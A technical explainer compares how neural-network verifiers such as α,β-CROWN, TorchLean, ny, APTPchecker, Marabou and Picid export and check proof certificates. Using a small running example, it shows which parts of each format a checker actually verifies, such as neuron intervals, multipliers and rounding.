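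Reusing the root's intervals also saves the checker work, because it verifies them only once. Each leaf then needs one output pass with its own α and β. If the producer recomputes intervals in a leaf, the checker must verify each recomputed interval it uses there.

The tree also allows a mixture, because the producer can store an interval at the highest node where it holds and CHECK_NODE passes it to every node below. To prove y ≤ 1.2 in the example, the producer keeps the root's intervals for z1 and z2 and adds only the upper end u3 = 1 in each leaf. To prove y ≤ 4/3, it doesn't need to add anything in the leaves.

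### Cutting planes

A cutting plane, or cut, is a linear inequality that the network satisfies but the relaxation lines do not imply. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN tightens its bounds with two cutting-plane methods, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS.

In the running example, a1 + a2 ≤ 2 is such a cut, since the secants allow a1 + a2 to reach 3. A checker can add it with a multiplier μ ≥ 0, as it does a split constraint:

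z3 ≤ z3 + μ(2 − a1 − a2).

For μ = 1, the right side is exactly 1, so z3 ≤ 1 follows without a split.

Checking the multiplier's sign is not enough for a cut, because a cut is a statement about the network that may be false, whereas a split constraint is true in its branch by definition. For example, the cut a1 + a2 ≤ 1, with the same multiplier, would give z3 ≤ 0 and the false bound y ≤ 0.

The checker therefore has to verify a proof of each cut before using it. For the cut a1 + a2 ≤ 2, one backward substitution proves only a1 + a2 ≤ 3, so the proof needs the three sign leaves from above. This effort is worthwhile if the cut replaces the same splits in many other bounds. If the producer has no proof for a cut because a solver returned only the inequality, it has to drop the cut before export and either accept a looser bound or split further.

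Cuts derived inside a branch depend on its assumptions, just as intervals do. For example, a1 ≤ 0 is a valid cut in the branch z1 ≤ 0 but is false at the root. Gokavarapu's design shares a learned inequality between branches only if it holds on the whole input region.

The same paper defines guarded certificates, which state their sign assumptions explicitly. Suppose that the constraints at a node, including the relaxation lines and the violated claim, have the form Av ≤ b, where v lists all the network's values. A guarded certificate consists of a set G of sign assumptions, called guards, and a vector λ of multipliers. With the guards' constraints included in A and b, the checker tests that

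λ ≥ 0, λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0.

If some v satisfied all the constraints, multiplying them by λ would give 0 ≤ λᵀb, which contradicts the third condition. So no counterexample at that node satisfies every guard in G. For the claim y ≤ 1.8 and the single guard z1 ≤ 0, this means any counterexample must have z1 > 0.

Gokavarapu proves this conclusion only for the node where the certificate was found. The relaxation lines come from neuron intervals, and if the producer computed one of those intervals under a sign assumption that is missing from G, the conclusion may fail in a branch with the opposite sign. To use the conclusion in another branch, the producer must add to G the sign assumptions behind every interval it used, and that branch must lie within the same input region.

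### Intervals that assume the claim is false

A verifier can also tighten intervals by considering only inputs that violate the claim. If no such input exists, the claim is true. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) introduced INVPROP, which does this without a linear programming solver. α,β-CROWN now includes INVPROP.

Take the claim y ≤ 5/3 in the running example, and assume that y ≥ 5/3. For any γ ≥ 0, subtracting γ(y − 5/3) can only lower the value of z1, so

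z1 ≥ z1 − γ(y − 5/3).

The root's intervals give y ≤ 2(x1 + 2)/3. With γ = 3/2, the right side is then at least x2 + 1/2, so z1 ≥ −0.5. The same calculation gives z2 ≥ −0.5. Over [−0.5, 2], the secants are 0.8z + 0.4, and

z3 ≤ 1.6·x1 − 0.2 ≤ 1.4.

So y ≤ 1.4, which contradicts y ≥ 5/3, and the claim is proved.

This works like a split on the output in which one branch needs no further proof. Inputs with y < 5/3 satisfy the claim already, and the calculation deals with the rest. As with β, the checker only needs to test that γ ≥ 0 and that the constraint has the right sign. (Kotha and colleagues once print the constraint for a violated property as f(x) ≥ 0. For a property of the form f(x) > 0, it should be f(x) ≤ 0, as in their formula.)

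The new intervals are not bounds for the whole box. At x = (−1, −1), z1 is −2, which is below −0.5. For the whole box, the calculation proves only y < 5/3, not y ≤ 1.4. When a claim is true, no input violates it, so any interval holds for the violating inputs. A producer that saved such intervals and used them for another claim could "prove" a false statement. For example, a classifier may need one claim for each rival label. Intervals that assume one rival wins are valid only for the claim about that rival.

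These intervals also need a different checking order. The new lower end of z1 depends on the interval of z3, a later neuron, and on the old interval of z1. The new upper end of z3 then depends on the new intervals of z1 and z2. Kotha and colleagues repeat such updates from the last hidden layer back to the input until the bounds stop improving. Each update is sound because it uses only bounds already proved. But if the witness contains only the final intervals, the justification for z1 and z3 appears circular, since each interval depends on the other.

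The witness should therefore list the updates in the order the producer made them, each with its slopes and its γ. The checker starts from the ordinary intervals, verifies one update at a time, and uses a new interval only after accepting it. In the example, the list is z1 ≥ −0.5, z2 ≥ −0.5, z3 ≤ 1.4.

In published tests, the method has helped robustness proofs only modestly. On four MNIST networks with 50 inputs each, Kotha and colleagues verified 154 cases instead of 149. On an object-detection network with 167,000 neurons, they applied the method to the last two intermediate layers and verified 54 of 116 difficult cases instead of 48. On benchmarks like these, a producer that can't record the updates could switch the method off and lose few proofs.

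The assumption that the claim is violated can easily get lost, as it does in Gokavarapu's definitions. The constraints at each node include the violated claim, but the paper's soundness condition requires every execution in the branch to satisfy them, including executions that satisfy the claim. Under that condition, the merge rule would accept z3 ≤ 1.4 as a bound for the whole parent region, although the calculation above proves it only for violating inputs. The verifier can safely reuse such a bound while it looks for counterexamples to the same claim. For any other use, the recorded assumptions must include the violated claim.

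## TorchLean's two certificate formats for CROWN-family verifiers

TorchLean, the Lean framework by George and colleagues, can read two kinds of certificate from a CROWN-family verifier. A leaf certificate lists the boxes left at the end of a branch-and-bound search, with output bounds for each box. A node certificate lists linear bounds for every step of the network's computation. Both can be described as "checked in Lean", but the checks involve very different amounts of work.

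TorchLean's *Verification* distinguishes three kinds of evidence. A statement is "proved" if Lean has a theorem about it, "checked" if a Lean program has recomputed an imported file or tested its structure, and "assumed" if the missing piece is taken on trust. An accepted certificate is "checked". To prove something about the network, one also needs a theorem about what acceptance implies and must establish that the theorem's premises hold for that file.

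### What a leaf certificate leaves to the verifier

α,β-CROWN exports a leaf certificate as a JSON file, a common text format for structured data. The file contains a root box and a list of leaves. Each leaf has its own box, one or more lower bounds called `lb`, and a threshold for each bound. A leaf counts as verified if at least one lower bound exceeds its threshold. One is enough when a counterexample would have to meet several conditions at once, because ruling out one condition rules out the counterexample.

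In the running example, with the box split at x1 = 0, the verifier checks the claim y ≤ 1.8 by bounding −y from below. The upper bounds of 1/3 and 5/3 on y therefore appear as −1/3 and −5/3.

| Leaf | `lb` for −y | Threshold | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 from −1 to 0 | −0.333 | −1.8 | 1.467 |
| x1 from 0 to 1 | −1.667 | −1.8 | 0.133 |

According to TorchLean's *Verification Certificates*, Lean checks that the dimensions and array lengths agree, every leaf lies inside the root box, and every leaf marked as verified passes the threshold test. Lean does not reconstruct how α,β-CROWN computed `lb`, and the documentation says the solver is still trusted for that computation.

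Lean couldn't recompute the bounds from this file, because the format has no fields for weights, neuron intervals or slopes. If a producer wrote −0.5 for `lb` and −0.6 for the threshold in both leaves, Lean would accept the file as support for y ≤ 0.6, even though y = 1 at x = (1, 0). Lean would also accept the same file for any other network with two inputs.

The nesting test is also weak because the current exporter computes the root as the smallest box that contains all exported leaves, instead of copying it from the original problem. The exporter's own leaves therefore always pass, even if some are missing. If the right half of the running example were missing, the root would shrink to the left half and the file would still pass. If a leaf were missing from the middle, the root would keep its full size, so its size wouldn't reveal the gap. A user therefore has to compare the root with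 the box in the original claim and test separately that the leaves cover it.

George and colleagues write that their checker validates coverage for branch-and-bound certificates. However, the documented tests for this leaf format do not include one for coverage, and an earlier version of the paper lists completeness of the branching among the things Lean does not yet check. Until the format has such a test, it is safer to assume coverage is unchecked.

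A structural check can still catch a damaged export, such as one that marks a leaf as verified when its numbers fail the threshold test. TorchLean also describes a possible stronger check that would recompute each leaf's bound and compare it with `lb`. That would require the network and, for optimised bounds, each leaf's slopes and multipliers.

### What a node certificate contains

A node in TorchLean is one operation in the network's computation graph, such as a linear layer or a ReLU applied to a whole vector. The node certificate has these parts:

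- `ctx` identifies the input node and its dimension.
- `ibp` gives an interval for each component of a node's value. For a node that feeds a ReLU, these are the neuron intervals, which TorchLean calls pre-activation boxes.
- `crown` gives two linear functions of the input for each component, one below its value and one above.
- `alpha` optionally gives the slopes of the lower ReLU lines.
- `beta` optionally labels ReLU neurons as active, inactive or undecided.

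The checker takes the weights from its own parameter store. It visits the nodes in order, recomputes each node's two linear functions from the functions of its parents, and compares the results with the file. This is the forward check described earlier. For the running example with slopes of 0, an honest certificate contains the following functions:

| Value | Lower function | Upper function |
|---|---|---|
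| z1 | x1 + x2 | x1 + x2 |
| z2 | x1 − x2 | x1 − x2 |
| a1 | 0 | (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 |
| a2 | 0 | (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 |
| z3 | −1 | x1 + 1 |
| a3 = y | 0 | 2(x1 + 2)/3 |

The last upper function reaches 2 at x1 = 1, which proves y ≤ 2.1 if everything before it is correct.

The format stores one slope for each ReLU neuron, whereas α-CROWN can use a different slope for each target. For example, the neurons z3 and z4 from the section on optimised runs need α1 = 0 and α1 = 1 for their best lower ends, but the certificate can hold only one of those values. The format also loses the cancellations that only backward substitution can find. A producer that runs ordinary α-CROWN must therefore recompute its linear functions by the forward rule before export, which will make some of them looser.

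If the file omits the slopes, TorchLean uses 1 when u > −l and 0 otherwise. The original CROWN rule differs only when u = −l. On the interval [−2, 2], for example, it gives 1, while TorchLean's default is 0. A producer that used the original rule for z1 and z2 and omitted the slopes would export 2·x1 − 1 as the lower function of z3. Lean would compute −1 and reject the certificate, although both functions are valid.

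### The node check takes the neuron intervals from the file

TorchLean's *CROWNNodeCert* accepts a certificate if the linear functions in the file agree with those that Lean computes from the parents' entries and the network's parameters. Lean uses the `ibp` boxes to draw the ReLU lines in this computation, but the node check, as documented, neither compares nor re-derives these pre-activation boxes.

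The false witness from the second section, which claims [−1, 0.2] for z3, can therefore pass. If the producer computes the upper function of y from that box and writes it in the file, Lean computes the same function, and the certificate appears to prove y ≤ 0.5. None of the documented tests compares the box with the upper function of z3.

Operations without their own linear rule depend on the boxes even more directly. The step function has rules for linear layers, ReLU, sums and changes of shape. For anything else, including tanh, TorchLean turns the node's own box into two constant bounds. If the file gives [0, 0.1] as the output interval of a tanh neuron, Lean takes its recomputed bounds, 0 and 0.1, from that same interval. The comparison then only checks the file against itself, so the proof has to establish some other way that the interval is correct.

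One way to justify the boxes is to check them first as an IBP certificate. TorchLean's separate checker for this format recomputes each box from its parents' boxes, and TorchLean has a theorem that such boxes enclose the true values for a supported set of operations. The published list of these operations includes linear layers, addition, ReLU, tanh and sigmoid, but not convolution.

This route is sound but can lose precision. In the example from the section on layer-by-layer checking, IBP can't confirm the interval [−1, 2] for z3, and the wider interval it does confirm is too loose to prove y ≤ 2.1.

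The certificate already contains enough information for a better test. Before drawing a secant, the checker could use the linear functions it has already checked to bound the pre-activation over the input box, and require the claimed interval to contain those bounds. For z3, the functions −1 and x1 + 1 give [−1, 2], so the correct certificate would pass and the one with [−1, 0.2] would fail. The test would evaluate one function at one corner of the box for each end of each interval, with no further backward substitution.

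### β as a label

In β-CROWN, β is a non-negative multiplier that adds a split constraint to the bound. TorchLean uses the same letter for something else. In TorchLean's *α/β-CROWN certificate step function (graph dialect)*, each entry of β is −1, 0 or 1, and the checker compares it with the neuron interval [l, u] from the file:

| β | Meaning | Test | Replacement for ReLU(z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | inactive | u ≤ 0 | 0 |
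| 0 | undecided | none | the usual lines |
| 1 | active | l ≥ 0 | z |

For the interval [−1, 2], Lean rejects both −1 and 1. For [0.3, 2] it accepts 1, and for [−2, −0.1] it accepts −1.

An accepted label doesn't tighten the bound, because a label is accepted only if the interval already shows the neuron to be stable, and the ordinary CROWN rule is exact on such an interval. Checking the label can reveal a disagreement between the producer's branch data and its intervals, but it doesn't prove the intervals correct. If a producer writes the false interval [−1, 0] for z3 and labels the neuron inactive, the label passes its test and Lean derives y ≤ 0.

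The labels work well with input splits because a smaller input box can make a neuron stable. In TorchLean's example, x is in [0, 1] and y = x − 0.5. On the half where x ≤ 0.5, y lies in [−0.5, 0], so the label −1 is correct and IBP can confirm the interval.

A sign split, by contrast, leaves the input box unchanged. In the branch z1 ≤ 0 of the running example, IBP still computes [−2, 2] for z1, so Lean rejects the label −1. The label passes only if the file contains an interval such as [−2, 0], which holds inside the branch but not on the whole box.

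The certificate has no field for the multiplier either, despite the β in the format's name. For the output q = a2 + x2 in the same branch, a multiplier of 1/2 improved the upper bound from 2 to 1. Labelling the first neuron inactive leaves the bound at 2 because a1 does not appear in q. Many β-CROWN proofs therefore cannot be written in this format without further splits.

### The theorem behind the node check

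The main theorem is `crown_checker_encloses_semantics`. TorchLean states it for an arbitrary step function, meaning any rule that computes a node's linear bounds from earlier entries. In plain words, it has four premises:

1. **Order.** Every node comes after its parents.
2. **Network values.** The value assigned to each node is the one the network computes from the values of its parents.
3. **Certificate entries.** Each entry is the result of applying the step function to the certificate.
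4. **Sound steps.** For the given network, input and certificate, each step produces bounds that enclose the node's value, provided that the parents' bounds enclose theirs.

The conclusion is that at the input x, each node's value lies between the values of its two linear functions. The proof is the induction over the nodes from the section on layer-by-layer checking.

The theorem applies to one input at a time. For a claim about a whole box, the premises must hold at every x in the box, and the checker must then take the extreme value of the output's linear function over the box. The conclusion applies only to nodes that have both a value and a bound. The file format permits empty entries, so a user should check that the output node's entry is not empty before relying on the theorem.

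The fourth premise depends on the neuron intervals. In the false certificate with [−1, 0.2], the entries follow from one another, so the third premise holds. At x = (1, 0), z3 is 1, which lies between its bounds of −1 and 2, but the ReLU step gives an upper bound of 0.5 for a3, whose true value is 1. The step is therefore not sound for this certificate, so the fourth premise fails and the theorem does not apply. The theorem is correct, but the program accepts the file without establishing all of the theorem's premises.

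TorchLean has made progress on the fourth premise. Its *CROWN/LiRPA soundness proofs (overview)* refers to a separate module with proofs for each operation in the α-CROWN and α/β-CROWN steps, named `alphaCrown_transfer_sound` and `alphaBetaCrown_transfer_sound`. These theorems do not prove that the intervals in a file are correct, and the documentation of the α/β step calls the boxes "trusted-for-this-theorem".

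For functions such as tanh and exp, the premise also includes an assumption about numerical libraries. The IEEE-754 standard for floating-point arithmetic does not fix the exact results of these functions, so libraries can return slightly different values. TorchLean can obtain rigorous intervals for them from Arb, an external library for arithmetic with error bounds, but the user must then trust Arb.

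Finally, the theorem uses real numbers, but the program that checks certificates uses floating-point numbers. TorchLean notes that connecting the running CROWN code to its formal model of 32-bit arithmetic needs another theorem. A complete claim for a node certificate would therefore include the intervals, the soundness of each step and the rounding, as well as that Lean accepted the file.

### One-sided comparison or match within a tolerance

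The published descriptions of TorchLean give more than one rule for accepting a certificate. In a code sketch for interval boxes, George and colleagues use the one-sided comparison, in which a claimed box may be wider than the recomputed one but not narrower. For α/β-CROWN certificates, they require the claimed and recomputed linear bounds to match after both are rounded to a fixed grid of floating-point numbers. According to its documentation, the node checker requires a match within an explicit tolerance because JSON stores the numbers as decimals.

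These rules can give opposite answers. The next table uses the upper function of z3, which Lean computes as x1 + 1, and an illustrative tolerance of 0.001.

| Claimed upper function | One-sided comparison | Match within 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 + 1 | accept | accept |
| x1 + 1.1 | accept | reject |
| x1 + 0.9995 | reject | accept |

The tolerance rule rejects x1 + 1.1, which is a valid bound, but accepts x1 + 0.9995, which is tighter than the bound proved in Lean. The node checker computes each step from the functions in the file, so an accepted error passes to the next node. Later layers can magnify it, as described in the section on recording a witness.

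A small tolerance on each coefficient can also allow a larger error in the function. For an image with 784 pixels between 0 and 1, errors of τ in every coefficient and in the constant can add up to 785τ. With τ = 0.000001, the bound at a single node could be too low by 0.000785 before any later layer magnifies the error.

A producer also has to allow for rounding in a different way here. Lean rejects linear functions that have been widened by more than the tolerance, so the producer can instead widen the neuron intervals, which the check does not compare, and compute the linear functions from those. The exported functions will then match Lean's, apart from small differences in arithmetic.

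### The MNIST test

George and colleagues tested bound computation in Lean on 30 instances with fully connected networks for the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. A Python program, which the user must trust, converts each network and property to JSON. Lean then computes output bounds and reports "safe" if they rule out a violation anywhere in the input region, or "unknown" otherwise.

The test compares IBP in Lean, CROWN in Lean, the same CROWN calculation with slopes imported from an α-CROWN run, and α-CROWN itself, whose output is not checked. Lean imports only the slopes and computes the rest itself instead of checking node certificates, which avoids the problem of false intervals in the file. The calculations use 64-bit floating-point numbers, without a proof about rounding.

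Two versions of the paper report the same numbers of proofs but very different times:

| Method | Proved, out of 30 | Time in the earlier version | Time in the May 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP in Lean | 0 | 2.43 s | 6.05 s |
| CROWN in Lean | 6 | 13.21 s | 22.60 s |
| CROWN in Lean with imported α | 6 | 7.99 s | 14.21 s |
| α-CROWN producer | 13 | 80.9 s | 8.39 s on CPU, 7.67 s on GPU |

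Neither version specifies whether the times are totals for all 30 instances or whether they include loading and conversion. Lean with imported slopes took about a tenth of the producer's time in the earlier version, but about 1.7 times as long as the producer on a CPU in the later one. The times are therefore poor evidence on whether checking a bound is faster than finding it. The methods also prove different numbers of claims, so even a well-defined ratio would not compare the time taken to find and check the same proofs.

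The earlier version also reports a much faster check, averaging 0.032 milliseconds, for a classifier of 8 × 8 digit images. That model is a single linear layer with no hidden neurons, so the measurement does not include any work on neuron intervals.

With the imported slopes, the number of proofs stayed at 6, while the producer reached 13. George and colleagues conclude that tighter results usually need better intermediate bounds, splitting, or both. On MNIST, better neuron intervals are a more likely reason for the difference than splitting, because α-CROWN can use optimised slopes to tighten them but does not split on its own. Splitting may matter more for ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for aircraft collision avoidance. In the earlier version's test, neither IBP in Lean nor the α-CROWN producer proved any of ten ACAS Xu instances, although some of those claims may be false.

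The upper bound on y in the running example behaves the same way. It uses only secants, so no choice of α improves it, but a narrower interval for z3 does.

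## Checkers that use exact multipliers or rebuild the intervals: ny, APTPchecker and Marabou

TorchLean's node check takes the neuron intervals from the file it is checking. Three other tools handle them differently, and the important question for each is what proves the intervals. ny writes its certificates in exact fractions, APTPchecker ignores the producer's intervals and computes its own, and Marabou attaches a proof to each bound it tightens.

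### Farkas multipliers

Backward substitution proves a bound through a series of replacements, but the same proof can be written as one weighted sum of inequalities. By Farkas' lemma, a system of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when some sum of them, with non-negative weights, gives a contradiction such as −1 ≥ 0. These weights are the Farkas multipliers, and they make up the vector λ in the guarded certificates described earlier.

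To prove that y stays below 2.1 in the running example, assume that some input gives y ≥ 2.1. Every quantity in the middle column is then non-negative:

| Premise | Non-negative quantity | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| the claim is violated | a3 − 2.1 | 1 |
| secant for a3 over [−1, 2] | 2(z3 + 1)/3 − a3 | 1 |
| secant for a1 | z1/2 + 1 − a1 | 2/3 |
| secant for a2 | z2/2 + 1 − a2 | 2/3 |
| input box | 1 − x1 | 2/3 |

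Substituting the formulas for z1, z2 and z3 cancels all variables and leaves a weighted sum of −0.1. A sum of non-negative quantities can't be negative, so no such input exists.

The multipliers come directly from the CROWN pass. When the secants replace a1 and a2, both activations have the coefficient 2/3, and x1 ends up with the same coefficient. The slopes α don't need a separate entry. The lower line a ≥ αz is α times the inequality a ≥ z plus (1 − α) times the inequality a ≥ 0, so checking that the multipliers are non-negative also checks that 0 ≤ α ≤ 1.

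This test does not detect a false premise. With the false interval [−1, 0.2] for z3, the secant becomes (z3 + 1)/6. For the false claim that y stays below 0.6, the multipliers are 1, 1, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6, and the sum is again exactly −0.1. A checker that adds these fractions without rounding error will accept the claim.

A complete certificate therefore needs multipliers for the intervals too. The upper end of z3 follows from the identity

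2 − z3 = (z1/2 + 1 − a1) + (z2/2 + 1 − a2) + (1 − x1),

in which all multipliers are 1. The lower end follows from z3 + 1 = a1 + a2, since neither activation is negative. With both ends proved, the secant for a3 follows from the earlier case split on the sign of z3.

### ny's certificates in exact fractions

alabsystems' *ny* is a verifier written in Rust that runs IBP, CROWN, α-CROWN and β-CROWN. It is pre-1.0 research software. For sequential, fully connected ReLU networks with up to 8,192 hidden neurons, it can re-derive the CROWN bound in exact fractions and write a certificate. The file contains the claim, the Farkas multipliers and the linear premises that they combine. ny checks the certificate before writing it, and a separate program called Clean can replay it.

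A checker that uses exact fractions doesn't need the rounding margins described in the section on recording a witness. Floating-point weights convert to fractions without loss, because each one is an integer times a power of two. For example, the 32-bit number nearest to 0.1 is 13421773/134217728. The fractions can become much longer in a calculation through many layers.

What the certificate proves depends on whether the file proves each secant or takes it as given. alabsystems does not specify which in its README, where the example certificate is shortened and omits the premises. If ny's exact calculation also covers the neuron intervals, the premises will be true when ny runs as intended. But Clean can confirm this only if the file contains the derivations, such as the identity for 2 − z3 above. Without them, an accepted certificate proves only that the claim holds if the secants are valid.

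The project's other formal proofs don't answer this question. Lean proofs cover the lemmas about certificates. Kani, a verification tool for Rust, checks a copy of the code that computes the relaxation lines, and alabsystems lists the connection to the production code as work in progress.

A user also has to compare the claim in the certificate with the one that ny reported. In the README's example, ny reports that a small network's output stays below 1.9999999, but the certificate proves only that it stays below 2. This is enough if the original property has the threshold 2.

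For the SAT ReLU benchmark, ny instead uses proofs from a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true. A Lean program replays these proofs for all 50 properties that ny reports as proved. The proofs concern logical formulas, so a separate argument has to connect each formula to its network.

### APTPchecker receives only signs

*Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2025) presents a proof format that many branch-and-bound verifiers can write, and a checker for it called APTPchecker. APTP stands for activation pattern tree proof. The proof lists the leaves of the search tree, and each leaf lists the signs assumed for the split neurons. For the claim that y stays below 1.8 in the running example, the main part of such a file would be:

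```
(assert (>= Y_0 1.8))
(assert (or
    (and (<  N_1 0))
    (and (>= N_1 0) (<  N_2 0))
    (and (>= N_1 0) (>= N_2 0))))
```

The top line states the violated claim, and the rest describes three leaves. The file contains no neuron intervals, slopes or multipliers, and the checker reads the weights from the network file.

APTPchecker first confirms that the leaves form a proper tree, which ensures that no sign pattern is missing. It then encodes each leaf as a mixed integer linear program containing the network, the input box, the negated claim and the leaf's signs. Gurobi, a commercial solver, searches for a solution to each program. If it finds one for any leaf, the checker does not certify the proof.

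Gurobi runs a new search at each leaf instead of replaying the CROWN bounds. At the leaf where z1 is negative, it still has to cover both signs of z2 and z3. It could prove the claim without the tree's splits, because three neurons are few enough for an exact solver. The tree helps by dividing a large problem into smaller ones.

### How APTPchecker obtains its intervals

Although the file has no intervals, the solver's encoding of ReLU needs them. For a neuron with pre-activation z, output a and interval [l, u], APTPchecker introduces a variable s that is either 0 or 1, and requires

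a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ s·u and a ≤ z − l(1 − s).

When s = 1, these constraints force a = z and keep z between 0 and u. When s = 0, they force a = 0 and keep z between l and 0. The encoding therefore matches ReLU for z in [l, u] and has no solution for z outside that interval.

A false interval can cause a larger error in this encoding than in CROWN. With the false interval [−1, 0.2] for z3, the encoding excludes every input for which z3 exceeds 0.2, so the largest possible y is 0.2. CROWN's false bound from the same interval was 0.5, and the true maximum is 1.

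According to the appendix of the version that Duong and colleagues submitted for review, APTPchecker computes these intervals itself. It starts from the input constraints and approximates each neuron's bounds layer by layer. For neurons that still appear unstable, it then optimises the lower or upper bound to try to prove them stable. Since the intervals hold for the whole input box, the checker can use them in every leaf.

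So a producer can't insert a false interval, but an error in the checker's own interval code could still lead to a false result. Duong and colleagues argue that the algorithm is correct if the solver is correct, but this also requires true values of l and u, and the appendix does not identify the approximation that supplies them.

Duong and colleagues tested the core algorithm with CrossHair, a tool that explores the possible paths through a Python program. They removed the optimisations for this test, including the search for stable neurons, so it did not cover the optimised interval code. They also assumed that Gurobi's answers were correct. The full checker has about 800 lines, compared with about 20,000 for a leading verifier, but it depends on Gurobi being correct, and Gurobi is much larger. They suggest using several solvers as a safeguard.

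### How many proofs APTPchecker could check

The evaluation used 16 ReLU networks, eight convolutional and eight fully connected, with 64 to 3,920 neurons each. Each network had 25 true properties, for a total of 400 problems. A problem counted as solved if verification, proof generation and checking all finished within 1,000 seconds.

In the submitted version, the verifier NeuralSAT with APTPchecker solved 363 problems, while Marabou with its own checker solved 70. The difference was largest on convolutional networks, at 177 problems to 1. These totals compare two combinations of verifier and checker, so they don't show how much of the difference comes from the checkers.

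The later conference slides by Duong and colleagues replace this result with a direct comparison of the two checkers on 54 problems that Marabou had verified. Marabou's checker took up to 785 seconds and APTPchecker up to 38. The slides list a mean of 4 seconds and a median of 204 for Marabou's checker, which is impossible because a median of 204 would put the mean at 102 or more. The two headings are probably swapped. If so, the medians are 4 seconds for Marabou's checker and 3 for APTPchecker, and the means are 204 and 9. The checkers would then be about equally fast on typical problems, but APTPchecker would be much faster on hard ones.

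The slides keep the results on proof structure, which vary considerably between verifiers:

| Producer | Sub-proofs per problem, mean (median) | Unstable neurons per sub-proof, mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 230 (180) | 414 (179) |
| NeuralSAT | 95 (36) | 601 (545) |

α,β-CROWN splits more often and leaves easier problems for Gurobi. Depending on the verifier and its settings, APTPchecker certified between 93.7 and 99.4 per cent of the generated proofs.

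In the submitted version, computing better intervals to find stable neurons increased the number of solved problems by 36 per cent. Each neuron that the checker proves stable removes a yes-or-no variable from Gurobi's problem. Another optimisation, which tries to prove a parent node directly so that the checker can skip its remaining leaves, added 5 per cent. Together they added 46 per cent.

### Marabou's vector for each bound

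Marabou is an exact verifier that combines a linear solver with ReLU splits. Its proofs also use Farkas multipliers, but apply them to equations instead of CROWN's lines. For each ReLU, Marabou adds a variable g = a − z, the output minus the input, which is never negative and is 0 when the neuron is active.

The equations have the form A·V = 0, where V lists the network's variables, each with a lower and an upper bound. A proof that no solution exists is a vector w with one number for each equation. These numbers can have either sign because they multiply equations rather than inequalities. Multiplying each equation by its number and adding the results gives an expression that must equal 0. The checker computes the maximum of this expression by setting variables with positive coefficients to their upper bounds and variables with negative coefficients to their lower bounds. If the maximum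 is below 0, the constraints contradict each other.

Marabou uses lemmas to justify bounds that don't follow from equations alone, as *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2026) describes. Each lemma has a ground bound, which a vector proves, and a learned bound, which follows from the ground bound by a rule about ReLU. For example, if a neuron's output is at most 5, its pre-activation is also at most 5.

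A proof of this kind for the claim y < 2.1 starts by assuming y ≥ 2.1. IBP supplies the starting bounds, including a1 ≤ 2 and a2 ≤ 2.

1. Since a3 is at least 2.1, the third neuron is active, so g3 = 0.
2. The equations give a1 = a3 − g3 + 1 − a2, which is at least 1.1. The neuron is active, so g1 = 0.
3. The same calculation for a2 gives g2 = 0.
4. Combining the equations gives 2·x1 + g1 + g2 + g3 − a3 − 1 = 0. The largest value of the left side is 2 − 2.1 − 1 = −1.1, which is a contradiction.

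This proof needs no splits or secants. It also works for any threshold above 1, whereas one CROWN pass proves only y ≤ 2. It is stronger because it assumes that the claim is false, so the learned bounds hold only for inputs that violate the claim, as in INVPROP.

### The Imandra checker and the starting intervals

Marabou's original proof checker is an unverified C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2025) describes a replacement written in Imandra, a theorem prover in which a user can write a program, prove it correct and run it. The new checker uses exact arithmetic. Its soundness theorem states that if the checker accepts a proof tree, the verification query at the root has no solution.

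The query already contains a lower and an upper bound for every hidden neuron. Marabou computes these bounds by propagating the input bounds forward, and the theorem takes them as given. Suppose a query for the false claim y < 0.6 contains an upper bound of 0.2 for z3. A split on the sign of z3 then gives two leaves. In the inactive leaf, a3 = 0, which contradicts a3 ≥ 0.6. In the active leaf, a3 = z3 ≤ 0.2, which also contradicts a3 ≥ 0.6.

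Imandra would correctly certify both leaves. The query has no solution, since no input gives both z3 ≤ 0.2 and y ≥ 0.6. But the query excludes the input (1, 0), where z3 and y both equal 1. To rule out this error, another program must prove that the starting bounds follow from the network and the input box. An IBP pass in exact arithmetic would be enough, because the starting bounds come from forward propagation.

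Desmartin and colleagues also implemented Marabou's ReLU lemmas but have not yet proved them sound, and they switched them off in their tests. Without lemmas, the proof above needs splits, for example on z3, then z1, then z2, in a tree with four leaves. On larger networks the number of extra splits can grow quickly, and Desmartin and colleagues call the lemmas "key to scaling to larger verification queries".

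The tests covered two small networks, with 137 and 32 ReLU neurons. Imandra certified all 456 proofs that were smaller than 5 MB. It averaged 24.6 seconds on the larger network and 26.7 on the smaller one, between four and five times as long as Marabou's search. The C++ checker averaged at most 0.03 seconds. Desmartin and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to exact arithmetic and to data structures, such as lists, that were chosen for ease of proof.

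### Picid writes the lemmas into the proof

*Picid* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) extends Marabou with a SAT solver and writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format for solvers that combine logic with arithmetic. Several existing checkers can read Alethe. The evaluation used Carcara, which uses exact arithmetic but has not itself been formally proved correct.

An Alethe step for linear arithmetic needs a multiplier for each inequality, but Marabou's vector w has entries only for the equations. Picid calculates the multipliers for the bounds from w. If a variable x has coefficient c in the combined equation, its bound gets the multiplier |c|. In the last step of the proof above, the bound x1 ≤ 1 gets the multiplier 2, and the bound a3 ≥ 2.1 gets 1.

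Picid also writes the ReLU lemmas as proof steps. Carcara checks the vector for the ground bound, then the logical steps that lead to the learned bound. So the proof file justifies the tightened intervals, which the theorem about the Imandra checker does not yet cover.

Sometimes Marabou's floating-point calculation produces a vector that fails a preliminary test. Picid then writes a "hole", an unproved step. Carcara reports a proof containing a hole as "holey", which means the proof is incomplete.

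On four benchmarks with networks of up to 1,024 neurons, the single-core version of Picid produced 510 valid proofs, 3 with holes and 1 that Carcara rejected. The success rate was 99.2 per cent, although Isac and colleagues report more than 99.9 per cent. These counts leave out claims that preprocessing settled, for which Picid writes no proof, and proofs that Carcara could not finish checking within the limits.

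The failures show that the checks are useful. In one case Picid reported a claim as true, but Marabou found that it was false. The holes in Picid's proof showed which parts of the search the error could have occurred in.

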